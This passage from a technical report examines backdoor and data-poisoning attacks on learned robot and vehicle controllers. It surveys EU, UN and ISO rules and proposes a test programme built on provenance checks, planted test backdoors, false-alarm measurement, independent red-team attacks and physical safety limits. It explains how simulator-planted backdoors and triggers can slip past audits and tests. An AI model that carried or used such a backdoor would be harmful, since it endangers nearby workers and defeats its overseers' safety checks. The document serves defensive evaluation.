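Article 15 does not apply directly to road vehicles, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The 2024 text did apply directly to machinery, so under that text Article 15 would cover a warehouse robot if its learned policy served as a safety component and the machine needed an outside assessment. A robot maker would have to check whether this is still true under the amended Act.

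The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from 20 January 2027. Several of its requirements are relevant to poisoning, although it does not use the word. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would lead to a hazardous situation. A machine whose behaviour develops through learning must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.

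That last requirement is valuable because it applies whatever the trigger is. If a separate, conventional controller keeps the delivery robot out of the forklift lane, a backdoor cannot send it there. But a robot can also do harm inside its permitted space, for example by driving too fast towards a person. The regulation requires technical documentation of testing and validation, but it does not specify a method for comparing a simulator with the machine or set a pass mark for resistance to poisoning.

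### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a United Nations forum for vehicle standards approved its first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules take the form of two parallel texts because countries belong to different agreements.

One is draft UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. It becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. The other is a Global Technical Regulation. Countries that have signed the relevant agreement, including the United States, are expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law. A country that finds it cannot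 do so must explain why in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

The global text requires simulation, track tests, tests on real roads, a safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Poisoning does not appear in that summary or in NHTSA's list of the draft's main parts, but both are too short to show what every clause covers.

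A separate UN regulation, No. 155, covers vehicle cybersecurity. The 2021 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires makers to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to test their security measures. Its list of threats includes malicious software and tampered updates but not poisoned training data. A maker could add poisoning to its own risk analysis, but the regulation does not specify a test for it.

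The driving rules go further on simulation. Elliot London, an engineer at the simulator company rFpro, writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft requires makers to document each simulator's limits, assumptions and numerical errors, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum accuracy and only requires quality to be proportionate to the risk. London's company sells simulators and so gains from such rules, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment proposed in June 2026 that would likewise require makers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

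These checks would help with the ordinary sim-to-real gap. In the small-car trials, some runs passed in the simulator and then failed on the real car, and a maker would now have to explain such a result. The checks would do less against a malicious simulator. Daze leaves the simulated physics correct, so engineers who compared ordinary scenes in the simulator and on the track might find close agreement even if the simulator had planted a backdoor during training.

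The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The text on EUR-Lex includes criteria for judging validation results from simulation tools and an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although makers may justify another measure. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 18 million hours. A fleet that exactly met the target would average 1.8 deaths in that time and have a 16% chance of none. So even a target for ordinary safety is hard to confirm from the largest mileage in Waymo's record. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

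### Technical standards and NIST's taxonomy

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but makers often use them as evidence that they have met a general legal duty.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as a camera that cannot detect a pedestrian in low sun. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria and must explain why their tests, including simulated ones, are suitable. The standard fits the ordinary sim-to-real gap well, but it is a poor fit for poisoning because its scope excludes cybersecurity threats.

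ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs and systematic errors in AI components. A policy that learned from bad data might fall within this scope, but the scope statement does not mention deliberate poisoning. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists many topics the case should address. Under UL 4600, a maker that relies on simulation must argue that the results are valid, but the standard sets no minimum level of safety for the finished product.

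ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and its 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. It also specifies a test for robots that work beside people, in which engineers measure contact force and pressure on the physical installation and compare them with set limits. These limits apply whether an accident, a bad design or a backdoor causes the contact. But a backdoored robot could pass if the trigger was absent during the measurements.

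The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences. It covers several forms of poisoning, including backdoor poisoning and direct tampering with a model. Makers and regulators could use its terms as a shared vocabulary for stating a threat model. The taxonomy is not a safety standard and has no approval test.

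| Law, standard or reference | Names poisoning | Simulator checked against physical tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes | No specific rule | Maker defines thresholds |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No, but covers intentional corruption | No specific rule | None for poisoning |
| UN rules on automated driving | Not in the published summaries | Yes, maker explains differences | No set simulator accuracy |
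| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not in its scope statement | Maker justifies its evidence | None for poisoning |
| ISO 21448 | No, excludes cybersecurity threats | Maker justifies its methods | Maker defines criteria |
| UL 4600 | Not in its scope statement | Maker justifies simulated results | None |
| ISO 10218 | No, but covers some cybersecurity | No specific rule | Contact limits, none for poisoning |
| NIST taxonomy | Yes | No | None |

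A manufacturer could comply with everything in the table without reporting how often its robot responds to a known trigger, or how much safety cost the robot accumulates when it does.

### General requirements or specified tests

The requirements in the UN rules are general by design. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

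There are good reasons for this. A driverless taxi, a warehouse robot and a robot arm have different sensors and can do harm in different ways, so one test would suit few of them. The defences also have different requirements, and a rule prescribing one might be out of date within a year. London also notes that a simulator's accuracy depends on how engineers configure it, which makes it difficult to set a universal threshold.

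Poisoning adds a further reason, because if regulators published a fixed list of triggers, an attacker could choose one that was not on it, and makers could tune their defences to the listed ones. Bera was least effective against a red bottle cap, so a test that used only a checkerboard would have overstated its effectiveness.

One argument for specifying tests is that general rules let makers choose how they test and what they report. A maker could meet a requirement for "appropriate" measures with a defence tested on Breakout against an attack that barely worked. It could report AUROC, recovered game scores or completed deliveries, whichever looked best, and an assessor would have no common basis for comparing two products. Crash statistics have the same problem on a smaller scale. IIHS could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies had not published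 their mileage.

Regulators can also specify tests for learned systems. The UN regulation on driver assistance has one annex on physical test specifications and another on the credibility of simulation tools, according to its table of contents on EUR-Lex. China's representative told the UN working party that China's own regulation would build on the global draft but add more detailed provisions. Regulators are still working on virtual testing. A UN workshop on replacing some physical tests with virtual ones left questions about credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unresolved, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A UN reference document on AI is not due until June 2027.

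For poisoning, the stronger case is for rules that specify the measurements and let the maker choose the defence. A rule could require measurements of cost and task success on the physical machine, with and without a working trigger, and with the defence on and off. An independent assessor could choose the triggers and keep them secret until the test, which would make it harder to tune a defence to them. The test would show whether the defence can stop a known attack on that machine, which none of the current rules requires a maker to find out. It would not show that the product has no backdoor, because the assessor would be testing triggers planted in a copy of the policy.

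## Tests needed before relying on a defence

The evidence so far would not justify relying on a poisoning defence for a delivery robot with a learned controller. The operator, the robot's supplier and an outside assessor could gather better evidence in seven steps, each addressing a different doubt.

| Step | Doubt it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the threat model | What the defence should achieve, and against whom |
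| 2. Check the origin of the data, simulator and weights | Whether someone tampered with training |
| 3. Plant known backdoors in test copies | Whether the defence stops a working backdoor on this robot |
| 4. Measure false alarms and their effects | Whether the defence causes more harm than it prevents |
| 5. Let an independent team attack the defence | Whether it works against attackers who know about it |
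| 6. Test the physical limits | How much harm the robot can do if the defence fails |
| 7. Release in stages and retest | Whether the results hold in daily work and after changes |

### The claim and the threat model

A testable claim needs numbers. For the delivery robot, the claim might be that the defended robot enters the forklift lane in at most 1% of its encounters with a trigger, and that when no trigger is present, its average cost stays within 25 per 1,000 steps and false alarms interrupt at most 1% of deliveries. The claim should also list the conditions it covers, such as speeds up to 1 metre per second, dry or damp floors, and any lighting from a night shift to direct sun.

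The limit for the forklift lane applies to encounters with the trigger, not to deliveries, because the attacker decides how often the trigger appears.

The threat model might allow the attacker to alter the training recordings, the simulator or the weights before the robot arrives, and to place objects in the warehouse later. It might rule out changes to the robot's software after delivery, but an operator whose supplier sends remote updates should not accept that exclusion. The supplier should put all this in writing before testing starts, so that nobody can choose a more flattering measure after seeing the results.

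### How many trials the claim needs

If a robot fails in a share p of trials and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is roughly 3/n. The table also shows the testing time if each trial takes five minutes, including the reset.

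| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 25 minutes |
| 10 | 26% | 50 minutes |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 250 hours |

SPiDR's hardware trials, with five or ten runs per policy, belong in the first two rows. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), researchers who test robot arms are often limited to 10 to 60 trials, and many don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid.

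Supporting the 1% claim would require 299 encounters with the trigger in which the robot never enters the forklift lane. If one entry is allowed, the test needs 473 encounters. The trials must also be independent. If engineers run the robot past the same trigger in the same place all afternoon, the light, floor and battery hardly change, so the runs provide much less information than the same number of independent trials.

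These counts work for failures that occur in ordinary operation. But suppose a backdoor's trigger turns up by chance once in 100,000 trials. The probability that it never appears in 2,995 trials is

(1 − 0.00001)^2,995 = 0.97,

so a test long enough to establish a 0.1% bound would miss the trigger about 97% of the time. For a 95% chance of meeting it even once, the robot would need about 300,000 trials, or nearly three years of testing day and night.

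*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) notes that plain random sampling is inefficient when extreme outcomes are rare. Importance sampling, the reweighting method that Dejavu uses, is a standard remedy. For example, engineers who know how often a floor is wet could test on wet floors more often than that and give those trials less weight. They cannot do this for an unknown trigger, so random testing cannot replace checks on the policy's origin, tests with planted backdoors or an attack by an independent team.

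### Where the data, simulator and weights came from

IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, ran the TrojAI programme to develop ways of detecting backdoors in finished AI models. It warned that a model is only as secure as the whole process used to produce its data and train it, and that this process may have little or no security. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet every public dataset and downloaded model it uses.

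A warehouse operator can still ask the supplier for a list of every dataset, simulator version, software package and weights file, with the source of each. Each entry should include a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching fingerprint shows that the operator has the file the supplier sent, but not that the supplier's training was clean. The list should also name any cloud provider that ran the training, because such a provider could tamper with the simulator, as Rathbun and colleagues point out.

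Engineers can also send the same states and actions to the simulator and to an independently built one, then compare the next states. Daze, an attack in which the simulator plants the backdoor, altered about 3% of training steps. At that rate, a sample of 100 steps would have a 95% chance of including an altered one, provided the simulator behaved the same way during the check as during training. Engineers would still have to distinguish tampering from ordinary differences between the two simulators.

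The other check is to train a second policy in the independent simulator and give both policies the same recordings from the robot's camera and scanner. Even two clean policies will disagree in places, but if one brakes and the other accelerates whenever a certain object is in view, the engineers have a reason to test the policies' response to that object. This only works for objects that appear in the recordings. The two simulators must also have separate origins, because simulators that share a physics engine or a downloaded warehouse model may share a tampered component.

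If the operator has the weights, specialists can examine them. Teams in the TrojAI programme developed two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off a backdoor. It needs much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models. Many robot policies are small, which favours weight analysis, but someone would first have to build a reference set of similar policies.

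A scanner's good record on other kinds of AI is not enough to recommend it. Reese and colleagues report that detectors developed for one type of model often failed on another and took significant work to adapt. The programme also found "natural Trojans", harmful responses that a model learns by accident, for instance because cows in its training images always stood on grass, so a scan may find a trigger that no attacker planted. If an orange cone makes the robot drive into the forklift lane, the operator should reject the policy even if the model learned that response by accident.

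Retraining from trusted sources is safer than trying to clean a suspicious policy. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem.

### Known backdoors on the real robot

To test the defence against known backdoors, the supplier has to train copies of the policy with backdoors planted in them, using the same type of network, sensors and safe RL algorithm as the product. The planted behaviour should be easy to measure but harmless, such as driving into a marked lane that contains foam blocks. Staff must label these copies clearly and delete them after the tests, because a copy installed on a working robot by mistake would be as dangerous as a real attack.

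A copy is useful only if its backdoor works. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes a tool for producing such test models. In its example from the Atari game Boxing, the researchers considered a backdoor successful if the policy averaged a score of 50 in normal games and below −50 in games with the trigger. They checked this during training with 20 games of each kind and measured the finished policy over 100 games.

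PNAct's definition of a successful backdoor would be a better test for the delivery robot because it includes safety cost. The supplier has to switch off the defence and confirm on the robot that each copy meets this definition.

Engineers then run each copy in a closed area under four conditions. The average costs below are invented.

| | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 20 | 21 |
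| Trigger present | 60 | 24 |

The trigger adds 40 to the cost without the defence and 3 with it, while the defence adds 1 in normal operation. To separate these effects, the engineers need to measure the cost with and without the trigger, both with and without the defence.

The robot's speed and braking limits can also block a harmful command, as Huang and colleagues suggested for the TurtleBot3. The engineers should therefore record the policy's commands as well as the robot's movements. Otherwise they may credit the defence with blocking a command that these limits blocked.

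Fu and colleagues evaluate detection, false alarms and recovery separately, and tests of a delivery robot should do the same. They should also measure the time from the trigger's appearance to the alarm, because an alarm raised after the robot has entered the forklift lane counts as a detection but comes too late to keep the robot out. If the defence raises the alarm in time in 95 of 100 encounters, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of timely alarms is about 89% to 98%.

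The tests need to vary the light, the viewing angle, the distance to the trigger, the sensor noise and the delay between sensing and movement. With three settings for each, there are 243 combinations. Testing each combination once under all four conditions takes 972 runs, or 81 hours at five minutes a run.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to test robots with fewer trials. The researchers varied the camera's viewpoint, the table's height and the object's position in tests on a real robot, with a limit of 100 trials. A statistical model, updated with the results so far, helped to choose the next trial. They compared six combinations of statistical model and rule for choosing trials.

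This approach could help engineers find the conditions in which a defence is weakest. However, the failure rate in these trials would not estimate the failure rate in the warehouse, because the trials are not chosen at random. The 299 encounters for the 1% claim should use conditions drawn at random from the range that the claim covers.

Engineers can also increase noise and delay beyond their normal levels until detection fails. If the robot's usual delay is 50 milliseconds and the defence still works at 150, the operator knows it can tolerate some extra delay from an ageing computer or a busy network.

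### Combining many simulated trials with a few physical ones

For average cost, simulation can reduce the number of physical runs. Engineers simulate a large number of deliveries. They also choose some layouts at random and run each one both in the simulator and on the robot. These matched trials show how far the simulator is off on average:

estimated real cost = average simulated cost + average of (real cost − simulated cost) over the matched trials.

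For example, suppose the average cost is 18 over 2,000 simulated deliveries. In a separate set of 40 matched trials, the average is 17 in simulation and 23 on the robot, so the simulated cost is too low by 6. The estimated real cost is 18 + 6 = 24.

How precise this is depends on whether the simulator can tell expensive deliveries from cheap ones. Suppose real costs have a standard deviation of 15, simulated costs have one of 12, and the correlation between matched costs is 0.8. The variance of the differences is

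15² + 12² − 2 × 0.8 × 15 × 12 = 81,

so their standard deviation is 9. The combined estimate is then 24 ± 2.8 with 95% confidence. The 40 physical runs alone would give 23 ± 4.6, and engineers would need about 107 of them to match the combined precision. Even the combined range extends to 26.8, so these trials don't yet show that the robot meets its budget of 25.

If the correlation were zero, the standard deviation of the differences would be about 19 and the combined estimate would be uncertain by ±6.0, so the engineers would do better to ignore the simulator.

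Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used this kind of estimate, with confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples. They tested two policies that pick up objects with a Franka arm. They scored the first policy on each of 60 objects, both on the arm and in simulation, averaging over five starting positions. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which saved more than 25% of the hardware trials.

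For the second policy, a large general-purpose model called π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When the team left out one difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved nothing. The simulator predicted that the policy would do worse from the difficult position, but it did not predict the smaller differences among the other positions.

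Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by a weight, which shrinks towards zero when the simulator is a poor guide. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is the variance from real runs alone multiplied by

1 − ρ² × k/(k + n),

where ρ is the correlation, n is the number of matched trials and k is the number of additional simulated ones.

In a test of automated driving at intersections, 138 real runs with matching simulations, plus 781 simulated runs, gave as precise an estimate of the average distance to the nearest vehicle as 807 real runs would have. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, probably because the simulator reconstructed the same scenes from recordings of the real drives.

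Results for a four-legged robot were much less favourable. Luo and colleagues compared its simulated and real errors in following speed commands across 200 matched runs and found a correlation of only 0.07. Using 50 of the runs to train a correction raised the correlation to 0.62, but those runs could not then be used for the estimate itself, and the variance fell by only 6%. A warehouse operator should therefore measure the correlation in a few dozen matched runs before running thousands of simulations.

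The simulated results could also come from a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's camera will show after each action. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that these predictions must follow the robot's actions faithfully and agree with real outcomes, as well as look realistic.

Mahboob and colleagues propose a method for simulators that do not closely match reality. Before each real trial, a set of varied simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the running average, and the method gives more weight to trials with more confident predictions. A simulator can therefore help even if its absolute values are wrong. But the weights can bias the estimate. Mahboob and colleagues prove that their method has a smaller expected squared error than a plain average only when the reduction in variance exceeds the square of that bias. This condition does not by itself give the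 upper limit that a safety decision needs.

All these methods estimate averages. Luo and colleagues warn that an average may hide safety-critical problems and that validation must also cover rare extremes and known types of failure. The matched trials would correct a simulator's average error whether or not the simulator was malicious. But if no trigger appeared in the real runs, the estimate would contain no information about the backdoor.

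### False alarms and the harm they cause

Suppose a warehouse makes 200 deliveries a day and its monitor uses the 5% threshold described earlier. False alarms would then interrupt 10 deliveries a day. If one sudden stop in 500 makes a load fall or causes a rear-end collision, the defence would cause an accident every 50 days on average.

A trigger that occurs by chance once in 100,000 deliveries would appear about every 500 days, and the defence would cause 10 accidents in that time. An operator would have good reason to switch off a defence with this record, even though a deliberate attack could be far worse than a fallen load and would not depend on chance. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would reduce the 10 accidents to two.

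To check the 1% limit, the robot could make 299 clean deliveries spread over different shifts, loads and weather. If none of them sets off an alarm, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 1%. A defence needs a true rate well below 1% to pass this test reliably. Even at 0.1%, it would pass only 74% of the time.

Engineers also have to measure what each intervention does. They can deliberately set off the alarm while the robot carries a tall load, goes down a ramp, crosses a junction or drives in front of another vehicle, and record whether the load moved, whether the vehicle behind could stop, and whether the robot blocked an exit. They should compare a sudden stop with gentler responses, such as braking gradually or pulling over. The best response may depend on where the robot is, because a stop that is safe in an empty aisle could leave it in the way of forklifts elsewhere.

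Defences that alter images or replace actions need the same kind of test. For example, the engineers could make TrustVLA erase a harmless object next to the robot's path from the image, and then they could measure how close the robot came to the object.

### An attack by people who know the defence

A supplier that tests its defence against backdoors it planted itself will tend to choose ones the defence can handle. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated "AI Red Team", a group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses, or a certification body. In TrojAI, research teams built the detectors, while other organisations produced the clean and backdoored models and tested the detectors on withheld data.

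For the delivery robot, the independent team should receive the defence's code, thresholds and calibration data, and its own copy of the policy to tamper with. The team succeeds if the robot exceeds its cost budget in the closed area and no alarm goes off in time. It also succeeds if it can set off false alarms at will, because anyone who could do that in the warehouse could stop the whole fleet by leaving an ordinary object on the floor.

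Little published research shows whether a defence would stop an adaptive attack. PolicyGuard and TrustVLA were each tested against one kind of adaptive attacker, both in simulation.

The result can't be given a confidence interval, because the team's attempts are not a random sample of possible attacks. If the team fails, the operator learns only that this team could not defeat the defence with the time and information it had. The report should therefore state how long the team worked, what it knew and which attacks it tried. If the supplier changes the defence after a successful attack, the team needs to attack the new version, because a defence that blocks one attack can still be vulnerable to another.

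### Physical limits that do not depend on the policy

If every defence fails, the harm depends on parts of the robot that the policy does not control. These include a speed cap in the motor controller, a separate scanner that stops the robot when a person comes too close, and an emergency stop.

The required separation follows from the stopping distance,

d = v × t + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. The table uses a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. The last column adds the distance covered by a person who walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second until it has stopped.

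| Speed | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 m/s² (dry floor) | 0.7 m | 2.6 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s² (wet floor) | 1.2 m | 4.7 m |
| 2 m/s | 1 m/s² (dry floor) | 2.4 m | 5.9 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 m/s² (wet floor) | 4.4 m | 11.1 m |

A scanner set to react at 3 metres would protect the person only in the first row. A speed cap is effective because halving the speed more than halves the stopping distance and cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter.

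Engineers can test the limits by replacing the policy with a simple program that sends the worst commands they can think of, such as full speed towards a dummy or a sharp turn with a tall load. They should also switch off the policy's computer while the robot is moving, cut the connection to the motors, and press the emergency stop while the robot is carrying its heaviest load on the slipperiest floor. If each test takes a minute, 299 of them take about five hours.

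The limits must be independent of the policy in practice. If the policy and the stopping system use the same camera, a dirty lens can disable both. If one software update can change both, one attacker can also change both. Engineers should check that the stopping system still works when they remove all of the policy's sensors and software.

Physical limits cannot prevent every harmful action. Zhang and colleagues point out that industrial arms restrict position, speed, torque and contact force, and may clip or reject commands that exceed these limits. But an arm can drop a workpiece or insert a battery the wrong way round with movements that stay within them. A delivery robot could leave a parcel of chemicals in the wrong bay or slowly park in front of a fire exit. The operator would need separate checks on where parcels go and where robots stop.

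### Staged release and retesting

A closed area cannot reproduce everything that happens on a working day. The operator might therefore start with one robot in one aisle at night, then run it during a working shift with a supervisor who can stop it, then run it without a supervisor, and only then extend the policy to the fleet. The operator could require 299 deliveries without an unsafe event before removing the supervisor, and 2,995 before extending the policy to the fleet.

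The operator needs to write the stopping rules before the first delivery. It might withdraw the robot after any unexplained entry into the forklift lane, for example, or if false alarms exceed 1%. It must also decide what happens to the count after a failure. A robot that fails in 1% of deliveries has only a 5% chance of completing 299 without a failure. But if the operator restarts the count after each failure and makes up to 10 attempts, the chance of passing rises to 40%.

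Checking the results every day and stopping as soon as they look good creates a similar problem. Some statistical tests account for repeated checks. Badithela and colleagues mention such tests for comparing two policies, and Tangri and Calliess use one in their Dejavu method to decide whether to approve updates.

During each release, the operator should keep part of the fleet on the previous version so that one poisoned update cannot affect every robot at once. A difference in behaviour between the two groups would also be a useful warning.

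New tests are needed after every significant change. This includes adapting a policy to the warehouse, because further training may not remove a backdoor, as IARPA warned and the INFUSE results showed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | Origin checks, planted backdoors, false alarms, staged release |
| New camera or scanner | Planted backdoors, false alarms, separation from people |
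| New tyres or brakes, or heavier loads | Stopping distance, effects of sudden stops |
| New version or settings of the defence | Planted backdoors, false alarms, independent attack |

### What the tests cost, and what they can miss

Suppose the supplier plants five types of backdoor. For each type, the robot meets the trigger 299 times with the defence on and 100 times with it off. It also makes one set of clean deliveries, 299 with the defence on and 100 with it off. At five minutes each, these 2,394 runs would take about 200 hours, or 25 working days. This estimate excludes training the test copies and paying the independent team.

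Larger machines take more time and people to test. In the 2020 trials with a full-size car, eight people needed half a day for about 25 runs, so 2,394 runs would occupy them for about 48 days. Badithela and colleagues say physical tests are expensive partly because people must reset the scene and record results by hand, and partly because few robots can run in parallel.

Few warehouse operators could afford this. But the supplier could check the origins, plant the backdoors and commission the independent attack once for each version of the product. The operator would then measure false alarms and stopping distances on its own floor, and manage the staged release. Suppliers may already have some of the equipment. Chen and colleagues describe it as standard practice to stress-test policies for safety-critical uses in simulators or controlled environments before release. Simulated trials can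 also save money by eliminating weak defences, since there is little reason to pay for 299 encounters on a robot if a defence cannot stop a working backdoor in simulation.

A more serious objection is that planted backdoors resemble only the attacks that researchers already know, so a defence could stop all five planted types and still miss a new one. In the TrojAI programme, some detectors failed on new types of model, which supports this concern. Planting more backdoors of the same five types would not address it.

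The supplier can at least measure how much worse the defence performs on unfamiliar attacks. It could develop and calibrate the defence on four types of backdoor, such as printed patches, arrangements of objects, sequences of events and sensor values. An assessor would then test the defence on a fifth type, such as backdoors planted by a simulator. Repeating this with each type left out in turn would give five results for attacks the defence was not designed to stop.

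If the defence stopped 97% of familiar attacks but only 60% of those left out, the operator should plan for a 60% chance at best of stopping a new attack, since a real attacker may well find one less familiar than any of the five. At that rate, the operator would have to set the speed cap and separation distance as if the robot had no poisoning defence.
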